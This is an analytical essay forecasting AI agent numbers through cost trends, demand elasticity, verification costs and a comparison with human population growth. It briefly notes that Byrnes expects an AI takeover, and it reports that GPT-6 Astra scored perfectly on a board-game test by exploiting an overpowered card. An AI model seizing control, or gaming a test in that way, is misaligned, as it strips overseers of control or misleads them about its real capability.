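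Broader measures of the market show a much smaller fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts the list prices of models for capability, much as an economist might adjust house prices for floor space. The adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Tracking the price of each existing model would have shown a fall of only 7% a year, because developers rarely cut the prices of old models and instead release better ones at similar prices.

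Half of Zhu's decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. There was no decline from January to July 2026. The estimate also depends on the capability scale. Leaving out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data barely changes the ranking of the models, but it lowers the estimated yearly decline to about 29%.

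The price per completed task would be more useful, but Zhu's estimates of it differ even in direction. The series starting in April 2025 rises 36% a year, the one starting in September 2025 more than doubles each year, and the one starting in March 2026 falls 38% a year. All three end in July 2026, and all have 95% intervals that include no change. The main weakness is that Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn an earlier result on the price per task. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest at each level, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

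American firms actually paid $1.15 per million tokens at the peak in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, a fall of 41%, according to data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending (Fortune, 2026). Part of this fall probably came from firms switching to cheaper models, since the leading models' share of use fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September. Switching can save a lot. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026) before the July price cuts, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 a task, about a third as much as Claude Fable 5, for nearly the same score. Luna cost about 80% less than Sol and scored eight points lower.

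The average price per token can fall without any change in list prices. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bills of coding agents running on Kimi K3. At the lowest reasoning setting, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. At the highest setting, cached input rose to 94% of the tokens. This shift makes the average token about 25% cheaper, even though the agent reasons more.

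Clubic's French news report *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* cites a Gartner forecast that the inference cost of an agent workflow could rise more than fivefold by 2028, despite more efficient models, because an agent makes many requests to finish one task.

| Series | What it follows | Period | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score | Three years to 2025 | 9- to 900-fold fall |
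| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold fall |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running the leading models on benchmarks | Same | 3- to 18-fold rise |
| Emberson and Roodman, from Pplware | Cost per question at a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold fall |
| Zhu | List price per token, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold fall |
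| Zhu | Price per completed task | Various, to July 2026 | Direction unclear |
| Ramp, from Fortune | Average price paid per token | March to September 2026 | 41% fall in six months |
| Epoch AI | Cost of chip performance | Since 2023 | 1.5-fold fall |

### When demand pushes an input's price up

An experience curve can stall if an input runs short. In the mid-2000s, solar panel makers wanted more refined silicon than suppliers could produce. The price of silicon soared, and panels stopped getting cheaper for several years even though production kept growing.

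High-bandwidth memory could have the same effect on AI chips. According to Epoch AI, the four main designers' spending on chip components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. Memory's share of component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

These figures combine price and quantity, though. Epoch AI links the rising share to the amount of memory on each chip, which doubled between Nvidia's H200 and its B300. Memory spending rose by about 57% relative to spending on all other components, less than the increase in memory per chip. The share could therefore have risen without any increase in the price per gigabyte. A shortage lets suppliers charge more, and they may well have done so, but the component data can't show by how much.

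Even a steep rise in memory prices would add little to the cost of an agent-hour. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, and that memory makes up half of this. If memory became 50% more expensive, the chip would cost $1,600 more to make, or 5% of its $32,000 selling price, and Nvidia might absorb some of the increase. Epoch AI also estimates that servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre, so the full cost would rise by at most 3%. A memory shortage has a larger effect by limiting how many chips manufacturers can make. Buyers then bid against each other for finished chips, and those prices can rise by much more than the cost of the memory.

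### Choosing a series for the forecast

Customers pay for finished work, so the best starting point is the cost per completed task at a fixed standard, including spending on reasoning, cached input and failed attempts. METR (2026) defines a similar measure as the lowest spending at which an agent reaches a chosen score. The measure is undefined for tasks that agents can't yet do at any price, so forecasters have to treat new abilities separately.

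Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accounts for both price and ability by estimating the longest task that an agent is more likely than not to complete within a set budget. The budgets range from a quarter to a thirty-second of what a person would cost. This estimate is close to what an employer needs to know before giving a job to an agent.

Turning cost per task into a number of agents takes one more step:

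> agents running = spending per hour × hours per task ÷ cost per task

If customers spend $100,000 an hour on tasks that cost $2 and take half an hour, 25,000 agents are running at any time. If cheaper chips cut the cost to $1 and the time stays the same, the same spending supports 50,000 agents. But if a better model cuts the cost to $1 by using half the tokens, each task also takes about half the time, so the number of agents stays at about 25,000 while the work done doubles. A forecast that includes the falling cost per task but not the shorter task time will predict far too many agents.

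No published series measures the cost of completed agent work well over several years, so the benchmark series have to be used instead. For tasks that agents can already do, a four- to fivefold fall each year is a reasonable central assumption. Gundlach and colleagues' threefold gain from algorithms, multiplied by the 1.49-fold gain in chip performance per dollar, gives 4.5. Emberson and Roodman's rate for capabilities two years old is 4.7. Both figures exclude much of the early fall that may come from shrinking profit margins, which can't keep shrinking for long. Zhu's results are a good reason to test a much slower rate as well.

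This rate doesn't apply to all spending, because buyers put some of the savings into better models. Suppose they spend $1 million on routine tasks and $1 million on tasks that need the best model available, and every task costs $1. A year later, routine tasks are 4.5 times cheaper, and tasks that need the best model cost three times as much, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range. Spending $1 million on each again buys 4.5 million routine tasks and about 330,000 that need the best model. That is 2.4 times as many tasks as before, rather than 4.5 times.

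Wright's law is best suited to modelling the part of the cost decline that comes from hardware. If all the improvement in chips came from making more of them, and growth in cumulative production slowed from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the cost of a routine task would fall about 4.1-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. Slower chip production would therefore limit the number of agents more by leaving operators with fewer chips than by slowing the fall in costs.

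## Estimating how much agent labour buyers will pay for

Chips limit how many agents can run, but buyers decide how many have work to do. A simple demand curve describes that decision:

> N = A × p^(−e)

N is the number of agents customers want to keep running and p is the price of an agent-hour. The price elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage rise in N for a one per cent fall in p. A covers everything else that affects demand, such as what agents can do and how many companies know how to use them. Agents don't earn wages to spend, so A depends on what people and companies want to buy.

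Customers spend N × p in total, which equals A × p^(1−e). Suppose they run 1,000 agents at $10 an hour, and the price then halves to $5.

| Elasticity | Agents at $5 an hour | Spending per hour (was $10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | $7,071 |
| 1 | 2,000 | $10,000 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | $14,142 |

The number of agents rises in every row, but spending rises only if the elasticity is above 1. Operators pay for new chips partly with what customers spend, so with an elasticity of 0.5 each price cut would leave them less money to expand.

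All three rows show movement along the curve. A demand shift, by contrast, is a change in A, which changes how many agents customers want at every price. If a better model can handle insurance claims that the old one got wrong, customers might want 3,000 agents at the original $10, which would triple spending.

The effect of lower prices is hard to separate from a shift in demand, because better models and lower prices arrive together. Li and Bye put the recent growth in leading developers' revenue at fivefold a year. If the price of comparable work fell 4.5-fold over the same year, customers bought 22.5 times as much of it. With an elasticity of 0.5, lower prices would explain a 2.1-fold rise in the amount bought, and a demand shift would explain the remaining 10.6-fold rise. With an elasticity of 1.5, lower prices would explain a 9.5-fold rise and the demand shift only 2.4-fold. Both elasticities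 fit the data exactly, but they imply opposite forecasts for a year in which prices fall 4.5-fold and models don't improve. Spending would fall by about half with the lower elasticity and double with the higher one.

A price cut on an existing model is a better test, because the product stays the same. OpenAI could provide one by publishing how much customers used Luna before and after its 80% price cut. Usage would have to rise more than fivefold for Luna's revenue to grow. Some of the new usage would come from customers switching from other models, so the result would overstate the elasticity of the whole market. The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra is a less useful test because, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it is both 20% cheaper per token than GPT-6 Astra and a better model.

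### The Jevons effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. The same can happen with computing. If a software improvement halves the computation and the price of each task, customers buy 2^e times as many tasks, and total computation changes by a factor of 2^(e−1). Total computation therefore rises if e is above 1, which is also the condition for spending to rise.

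Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build a model in which demand for computation is this elastic. They treat AI models as a kind of capital that companies rent to run agents. Each company chooses how complex its agents are, meaning how long they reason, how much context they keep and how many tools they use. More complex agents produce more but use more tokens. When tokens become cheaper, companies sell more of their product and redesign their agents to use more tokens per unit sold.

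Total spending on tokens rises after a price cut if the redesign is large enough:

> percentage rise in complexity per 1% price cut > (1 − percentage rise in output) ÷ (percentage rise in tokens per 1% rise in complexity)

For example, suppose a 1% price cut raises output by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in complexity raises token use per unit by 0.9%. Spending then rises only if companies make their agents at least 0.56% (0.5 ÷ 0.9) more complex.

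Zhang and Zhang simulate halving the price of tokens. Reasoning depth rises by 45%, memory by 38% and tool use by 25%, and they report a price elasticity of token demand of 1.42. They conclude that spending rises, but this depends on how they calculated the elasticity. If they measured percentage changes from the midpoint, as economists often do for large changes, token use rises 2.8-fold and spending rises 40%. If they measured them from the starting values, as their formula suggests, token use rises 71% and spending falls by about a seventh.

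Even on the first reading, much of the extra computation goes into doing each job more thoroughly. If tokens per job rose 45%, in line with reasoning depth, the number of finished jobs would rise only 1.9-fold. If agents processed tokens at the same speed as before, 2.8 times as many would be running at once, because each job would also take 45% longer.

Several assumptions produce this result. In the model, extra complexity always raises output, with diminishing returns but no ceiling, while token use rises only linearly. Companies can also hire workers and buy electricity without limit and without driving up wages or energy prices, which Zhang and Zhang acknowledge as a limitation. The model has no separate cost for checking agents' work. Zhang and Zhang describe the simulation as empirical validation, but it uses no data on how customers responded to an actual price cut. The simulation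 shows that highly elastic demand is possible, and 1.42 is best treated as one value to test.

### Signs of a shortage

Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis found signs that demand for tokens was outgrowing supply. It estimated supply using its three scenarios for Nvidia's Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, which assume that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second. The scenarios differ in input length, with 8,000 tokens representing general use, 25,000 about the average request from a coding agent, and 128,000 long agent sessions. The 3.4 million Blackwell chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

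Epoch AI estimated potential demand by assuming that software engineers who used AI daily would all use as much as the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including about 1 million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough to buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI applied both daily figures to the 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers who used AI daily, which gave potential demand of 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second.

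Token use at Google and across all providers had been growing about tenfold a year, while capacity had been growing 3.4-fold. If both rates continued, the ratio of demand to supply would grow 2.9-fold each year. The table shows how long demand would take to catch up with supply, starting from Epoch AI's figures.

| Input per request | Capacity, in output tokens a second | Time to shortage, low demand | Time to shortage, high demand |
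|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 months | Already short |

The high estimate of demand is hard to believe because it treats a spending limit at one rich company as typical spending everywhere. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 a day for 250 working days a year, the total would exceed $1 trillion a year for coding agents alone. Few employers would pay that much at current prices, and a demand curve should count only the agent labour that buyers would pay for.

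Actual use was also well below capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 5 billion tokens a second across all providers, probably including the tokens that models read. With 25 tokens read for every one written, that is about 190 million output tokens a second, or 3% of capacity in the middle scenario. This comparison overstates the unused capacity, because chips also train models and many customers use larger models than Kimi. GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much as Kimi per output token. If half of GPT-5.5's price was gross margin and Kimi was priced near cost, as Epoch AI guesses, GPT-5.5 would need almost four times as much computing power per token.

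The best direct evidence of a shortage is that Anthropic cut customers' usage limits at peak hours and offered incentives to use Claude at other times. Customers wanted more than it could supply at its prices. But the incentives also suggest that it had spare capacity outside peak hours, so the shortage may have been much smaller on average than at the peak.

Two later observations are consistent with strong demand but are weaker evidence of what customers will pay. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, had recently been doubling about every month. The researchers presumably don't pay those prices, so this shows how much people use agents when someone else pays. In November 2026 Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply, but the companies buying the chips are betting on future sales of AI services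 that may not come.

Elasticity also affects how much a shortage raises prices. If customers want 1.5 times as many agents as operators can run, the price has to rise by a factor of 1.5^(1/e), where e is the elasticity, to bring demand down to supply. That is a 31% rise with an elasticity of 1.5, but a 125% rise with an elasticity of 0.5. Epoch AI expects higher prices for the largest models to push everyday users towards smaller ones. The total number of agents could then keep growing during a shortage of the best agents.

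### The revenue gap

Li and Bye's October 2026 estimate suggests there will be excess capacity. At current prices, a fifth of their projected computing power would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, but revenue is on trend to reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. That would pay for only 4% to 8% of the computing power.

The comparison is rough because the $1 trillion is for leading developers, while the capacity includes chips that other companies will use. Revenue from smaller developers and from companies that host open models would narrow the gap. Some of the chips may also still have no data centre to run in at the end of 2027.

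A fifth of the capacity could run 6 to 34 million top-model agents. Dividing the implied revenue by the hours they could work gives about $9 to $100 per agent-hour, depending on which ends of the revenue and agent ranges are paired. At the upper end, an agent would cost as much as a software engineer. Customers would have to find enough valuable work to keep millions of agents busy day and night at those prices.

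The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that prices stay unchanged. Duane McMullen, a reader, objected in a comment that prices had been halving every quarter. The table applies that rate and several others over the 15 months from October 2026 to the end of 2027.

| Change in price | Annual revenue from a fifth of the capacity |
|---|---|
| None | $2.6–5.3 trillion |
| One 20% cut, as with GPT-6.2 Astra | $2.1–4.2 trillion |
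| 1.7-fold fall per year, Zhu's rate | $1.3–2.7 trillion |
| 4.5-fold fall per year | $0.4–0.8 trillion |
| Halving every quarter | $0.08–0.17 trillion |

The last two rows, which appear to turn the gap into a shortfall of capacity, assume that each chip still does the same amount of work. But prices fall partly because better software lets a chip do more. If software doubles a chip's output and the price of that output halves, the chip earns the same as before. About threefold of the 4.5-fold yearly fall in prices comes from better algorithms, and only the remaining 1.5-fold reduces what a given chip can earn. With that correction, the fourth row becomes $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion. This is still more than the revenue trend, so McMullen's point narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it.

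The demand curve shows what would happen if operators cut prices until they had sold everything. Suppose buyers would spend $1 trillion a year at current prices, but operators have 2.6 to 5.3 times as much agent labour to sell as that would buy. With an elasticity of 1.5, prices would have to fall by a factor of 1.9 to 3, and spending would rise to between $1.4 trillion and $1.7 trillion. With an elasticity of 0.5, prices would have to fall by a factor of 7 to 28, and spending would drop to between $190 billion and $380 billion. Operators would probably leave chips idle rather than accept prices that low, because the revenue might not cover electricity and other running costs.

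### When agents fail

An agent's success rate affects how much agent labour buyers will pay for. If half of all attempts fail at random, and customers can spot the failures for free, each finished job costs twice as much. Suppose customers would run 1,000 agents if they were perfectly reliable. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, they would buy only the work of 354 reliable agents, which would take 707 unreliable ones. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would buy the work of 707 reliable agents, which would take 1,414 unreliable ones. Poor reliability can therefore increase the number of agents running while reducing the amount of useful work done, as in the second case.

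Real failures are less random. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) gave AI models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they expect of staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. They handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts, so running them again would often repeat the failure. The score measures how much of the grading rubric a model satisfied, so a model can score 65% without finishing 65% of the jobs, since a research plan that satisfies two-thirds of the rubric still needs someone to finish it.

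Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. None met the standard for an employee. A single research organisation supplied the tasks and its staff judged the answers, so other workplaces may get better or worse results. But the test is closer to an employer's decision than most benchmarks, because models have to gather context and use tools. In an earlier attempt to automate the work of Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, AI had failed every task.

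Similarly, AI still fails at most freelance projects but is improving fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare AI's work on paid projects with a professional's. The share of projects on which the best AI did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5% at the index's launch to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. A client who assigned every project to that model and accepted only work of that standard would review about six submissions for each one accepted.

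Price matters even when agents can do the job. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say that many tasks are already not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2. They give no figures, but this is why their benchmark covers high-value fields such as chip design and trading and leaves out government and real estate. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 on one test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task, although the comparison is not entirely even because Fable's score leaves out nine of the 122 tasks. If OpenAI's figure is roughly right, many jobs that aren't worth giving to Fable could be worth giving to Astra.

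### The cost of checking

A buyer pays for checking as well as for the agent:

> gain from a job = success rate × value of the job − cost of the agent − cost of checking

Suppose a finished job is worth $40, the agent costs $2 and succeeds 60% of the time, and an employee who earns $60 an hour spends 15 minutes checking the result. The company gains an average of 0.6 × 40 − 2 − 15, or $7, per job. If checking took half an hour, the company would lose $8 per job. Cutting the agent's price wouldn't make the job worth giving to it, because the company would lose $6 even if the agent were free.

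Checking also makes demand less sensitive to the agent's price. If customers respond to the full cost of a job with elasticity e, then:

> elasticity for the agent's price = e × cost of the agent ÷ (cost of the agent + cost of checking)

If e is 1.5 and checking each job costs $15, the elasticity of demand with respect to the agent's price is 1 when the agent costs $30, but only 0.18 when it costs $2. Halving the price from $2 to $1 would raise the number of jobs by about 10%, compared with 183% if no checking were needed. Checking also lowers demand at every price. For example, adding $15 of checking to a $2 job would cut the number of jobs by 96%, so customers who would have run 1,000 agents would run about 40. A forecast with a constant elasticity above 1 can therefore greatly overestimate demand as agents become cheap.

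Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's capacity to verify AI's work will become the main limit on economic growth. The cost of automating a task falls with the cost of computing, but the cost of verifying it depends on human time. They point out that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. Longer and riskier jobs take more checking. The supply of skilled checkers may also shrink, because junior staff learn by doing the routine work that agents take over. The argument is theoretical, and it would weaken if people could safely leave most checking to machines. Catalini and colleagues think using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both can miss the same errors.

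Their model also implies that companies may find it profitable to use agents' work without checking it, because they keep the gains while others bear some of the harm. Limited checking would then reduce the amount of reliable work without greatly reducing the number of agents running.

The cost of checking also depends on how agents work together. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) model it as proportional to k^γ, where k is the number of agents or services in a task. A task with four agents costs twice as much to check as a task with one if γ is 0.5, and eight times as much if γ is 1.5. They expect a γ below 1 when companies can reuse the same tests across many tasks, and higher costs when each agent's work depends on the others'. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds software for businesses using agents, so they have an interest in the optimistic case of a low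 γ, but they say it may not hold.

### More code than software

Software engineering should be one of the easier fields for agents, because automated tests can catch many mistakes. Yet Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Companies still have to decide what to build, review the code, test the whole product and release it.

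A simple calculation shows how these other steps limit the value of coding agents. Suppose each release requires coding and other work in sequence, and AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast without speeding up the rest:

> growth in releases = 1 ÷ (1 − c + c ÷ 2.8)

Here c is coding's original share of the time. If releases grow 1.3-fold, c is about 36%. Doubling the speed of coding again would raise releases by only another 9%, and instant coding would bring the total increase to 56%. A company that doubled its coding agents would pay for a lot more agent time to get that 9%, so it would stop adding agents long before it ran out of code to write.

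The calculation uses the highest estimate for coding activity, so it probably exaggerates the gap. Some of the extra code may also have gone into larger releases, or into products that weren't ready yet. The limit could rise if agents also became good at reviewing and testing, because c would then cover more of the work.

### Choosing a demand curve

Evidence on elasticity is too weak to support a single value, so a forecaster should try several, such as 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The example below measures agent work in completed tasks. It assumes that the price of a task falls by a factor of 4.5 in a year and that better models double the amount of work customers want at any given price.

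| Elasticity | Growth in tasks customers want |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2-fold |
| 1 | 9-fold |
| 1.5 | 19-fold |

Capacity to complete tasks might grow 7.5- to 14-fold in the same year, if hardware capacity grows 2.5- to 4.6-fold and better algorithms triple the work that a given amount of hardware can do. If supply and demand start in balance, only the middle elasticity keeps them roughly balanced. An elasticity of 0.5 leaves chips idle or pushes prices down further, while 1.5 creates a shortage and pushes prices up.

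It also helps to make separate forecasts for work that software can check and work that people have to check. An elasticity of 1 or more is plausible for the first group. For the second, the forecaster can add the cost of checking to the agent's price and apply the elasticity to the total. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 tasks at $9 each, checking costs another $15 per task in the second group, and the elasticity is 1 in both. If the agent's price falls 4.5-fold to $2, customers want 4,500 tasks in the first group but only about 1,400 in the second.

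## Testing the comparison with human population growth

A one-year forecast can rest on a guess about how much improved models will raise demand for agents. A longer forecast needs a reason to expect demand to keep growing, and people often look for one in human history. The world has almost 50 times as many people as it had 2,000 years ago, and employers still find work for most adults. Demand for agents may likewise grow along with their number, or buyers may eventually have enough of them, as with an ordinary manufactured good.

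### Byrnes's trilemma

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would bring three well-supported economic principles into conflict:

- A growing population doesn't run out of work. Extra workers may lower wages for a while, but people find new productive things to do, and labour keeps its value or gains some. Dense cities, for example, are engines of growth.
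- A product in greater demand gets cheaper. The price may rise at first, but then manufacturers expand, and costs fall through scale, research and experience (Wright's law).
- The world economy doesn't grow by far more than 100% a year for any length of time. It never has.

Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. No such system exists yet. He also assumes free markets, the rule of law and no AI takeover, though he expects a takeover.

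He asks what would happen to the price of the chips, electricity and robots. If AGIs are like workers, they keep finding valuable things to do however many there are, so the price stays high and human workers would keep a well-paid niche. If AGIs are like a product, the price falls towards the cost of production, and human workers would compete with something so cheap that their wages wouldn't buy enough food.

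Byrnes guesses that AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour at today's prices, based on how much computation a brain does. This is hard to reconcile with Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which implies that one worker would need about four of OpenAI's H100-equivalents (480,000 ÷ 116,000). Four H100s rent for more than $0.10 an hour, so the guess can be right only if a brain does far less computation than Carlsmith estimated.

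Byrnes describes a race between supply and demand, and leaves open which of the two prices would result. When the price is high, making AGI is very profitable, so supply grows quickly, and when it is low, using AGI is very profitable, so demand grows quickly. In between, both grow. The price depends on which is growing faster, but the quantity of AGI rises in every case. Byrnes concludes that the economy would grow by far more than 100% a year, so he rejects the third principle.

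Ordinary goods and ordinary workers don't cause runaway growth because demand for the goods and the supply of workers are both limited. In Byrnes's example, if demand for socks quadrupled overnight, factories would catch up within weeks or months, the price would return to about its old level, and people would have enough socks. Human workers keep finding new things to do, but nobody can manufacture more of them. AGI would have neither limit, because it could be manufactured and would keep finding new things to do.

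In an August 2025 follow-up, Byrnes offered humanity as a precedent, since a few thousand early humans grew to 8 billion through the same kind of feedback. He thinks AGI could multiply much faster, and points out that a cyanobacterium can copy itself in a day from common materials and sunlight.

### What his readers objected to

One reader asked what units the price was in, which matters because a chip's price can be high compared with the value of its work but low compared with the size of the economy. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and does work worth $2.50. If the economy grows tenfold and neither figure changes, the rent is still 80% of the value of the work, but its share of the economy is a tenth of what it was. The first two principles therefore conflict only if one worker's output stays a roughly constant share of the economy.

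Another reader argued that even if human wages bought less of some goods, manufactured goods could fall in price faster than wages, so that people lived better than they do now. Byrnes basically agreed, provided that people kept their property and could enforce their laws. But he told a third reader that the price of AGI couldn't stay both high and low. A forecast of agent numbers can avoid this dispute by comparing an agent's revenue with its running cost, because the difference pays for more agents.

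Readers also objected that there would be many markets for AI labour. Supply might grow faster than demand in one and slower in another, so an average across them could mislead. During the COVID pandemic, for example, average hourly earnings jumped because the mix of jobs changed. Others suggested that human workers might keep a few valuable niches. Byrnes responded by asking why a superintelligent chief executive would hire a person when another copy of itself was cheaper. He made an exception for jobs where customers want a human, but said those customers would need some income other than wages.

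Another reader thought that the newest AI would be expensive and two-year-old AI cheap, as they are now, and the price data support this. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of achieving a fixed test score fell about 13-fold a year, while Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models rose. The market for the newest agents can therefore resemble a market for scarce talent, while the market for older agents resembles one for cheap, mass-produced goods.

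The longest exchange was about equilibrium. A reader said that the price depends on how far supply and demand each shift, and that the market reaches a new equilibrium after every shift. Byrnes replied that the market would never settle, because more supply makes room for more demand and more demand makes room for more supply, until solar cells and factories cover the Earth. The two mostly mean different things by "equilibrium", since buyers and sellers can agree on a price every day even if both want to trade more the next day. A forecast depends on how fast supply and demand each expand, and Byrnes gives no figure for either.

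### How human populations grew

Around 1800, Thomas Malthus argued that population grows until people can barely feed themselves. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) combined this argument with the idea that more people means more inventors.

In Kremer's model, output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is the population. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last, and α is below 1. Population rises when income per person is above a subsistence level and falls when it is below. If α is 2/3, doubling A lets the same land support eight times as many people. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology grows at a rate of g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Putting these together gives:

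> growth rate of population = g × p ÷ (1 − α)

A larger population therefore grows at a faster rate. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population going back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points a year faster. He also compared societies that had no contact with each other and found that those with larger initial populations developed technology faster. The early population figures are rough, but growth clearly sped up over most of history.

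Population growth has slowed since 1963, when it peaked at just over 2% a year, according to Ortiz-Ospina's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026). StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives a rate of 0.83% for 2026, based on United Nations projections. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* reports that the population grew by 69 million in the year to October 2025. Extending Kremer's line to today's 8.3 billion people would give growth of 4.3% a year, about five times the actual rate.

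In 1960 three engineers extrapolated a similar equation and concluded, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. According to Kremer, they left out that once incomes are high enough, people have fewer children as they get richer, and technology improves faster than population grows. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) reports that average fertility has fallen from over five children per woman in the 1960s to 2.3. The UN expects the population to peak at just under 10.3 billion in 2084.

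The economist Charles Jones changed the research side of the model, because ideas may get harder to find as technology advances:

> growth rate of technology = g × p ÷ A^(1−φ)

If φ is 0.5 and A has risen fourfold, it takes twice as many people to keep technology growing at the same rate. In the long run, the growth rate of technology is the growth rate of population divided by 1 − φ, so population growth of 1% a year gives technological growth of 2% a year. If population stops growing, progress slows towards zero. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, finds that if population shrinks, living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

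AI researchers could take the place of the missing people, as many forecasts of very fast growth assume. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critical essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes forecasts that define explosive growth as 30% a year. The table compares that threshold with human growth and with the growth in hardware capacity for agents.

| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time |
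|---|---|---|
| Human population in 2026 | 0.83% | 84 years |
| Human population in the 1960s, its fastest decade | 2.0% | 35 years |
| World economy, historical average | 3.5% | 20 years |
| "Explosive" economic growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Economy that doubles every year | 100% | 1 year |
| World capacity for agent inference, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 360% | 5.5 months |

The last row shows what hardware could run, so it isn't a growth rate for agents in use. But it reveals a weakness in the comparison. The evidence that growing populations keep finding work comes from populations that took at least 35 years to double, so employers, schools and cities had a generation to adjust. We can infer little from it about what would happen if the number of workers doubled in six months.

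### Finding and learning new work

Byrnes argues that a trillion hammers would be almost worthless because nobody has that many uses for a hammer, whereas a trillion AGIs could look for new uses themselves.

Today's agents are somewhere in between, because they can do many kinds of work but a person usually decides what needs doing. Byrnes wrote in August 2025 that a language model would fail if someone asked it to found a company and run it for years. Agents have improved since then, but none met the standard for an employee in Hong's November 2026 test of tasks from a research organisation.

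It is less clear whether agents can learn a job by doing it. Epoch AI tests this by having models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. The first results, published in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), showed no improvement across 30 playthroughs and scores far below those of expert humans. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has seen average scores above the human median. However, Astra got perfect scores on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. A high average also doesn't prove that a model learns from practice, since it might play just as well in its first game.

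The assumption that agents find their own work holds only for hypothetical AGI. Until agents can do this, demand for them will grow only as fast as people think of uses for them and reorganise jobs around them. This lowers the forecast, probably most in later years, when companies have used up the obvious applications.

### Who buys the output

A larger human population also buys more, whereas agents depend on others to buy what they produce. Economists often approach the question of demand through Say's law, which holds that total supply creates its own demand because selling one product provides the income to buy another.

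A reader of Byrnes's August follow-up used Say's law to ask where the extra demand would come from. Byrnes replied that when a human population grows, production and demand rise together, and that the same would be true of AGIs. Another reader objected that people buy some things for their own sake, while it isn't obvious that an AI would. Byrnes asked the reader to imagine AGIs that wanted films and cars, and then AGIs that wanted to cure cancer or build quantum computers. He said people already spend money on ambitious projects, such as the $2 billion a year Jeff Bezos puts into his rocket company.

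The reader replied that it matters whether the spender expects a financial return. Bezos can spend his own money on rockets without expecting one, but if every major listed company did the same, investors would lose the profits they were counting on and the economy could collapse. Byrnes considered this an accounting question that doesn't affect how many AGIs exist or what they do.

The accounting does matter for the agents in this forecast, because operators need money to pay for chips and electricity, and agents that worked only on their own projects wouldn't bring in any. The assumption holds today in a weaker form, because people and companies spend the income that agents help produce.

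That spending could still fall short. The Foundation for American Innovation essay argues that if owners spent all their income building more machines, production would outgrow consumption and profits would collapse. But it says any shortfall should be temporary, because governments and central banks can support spending.

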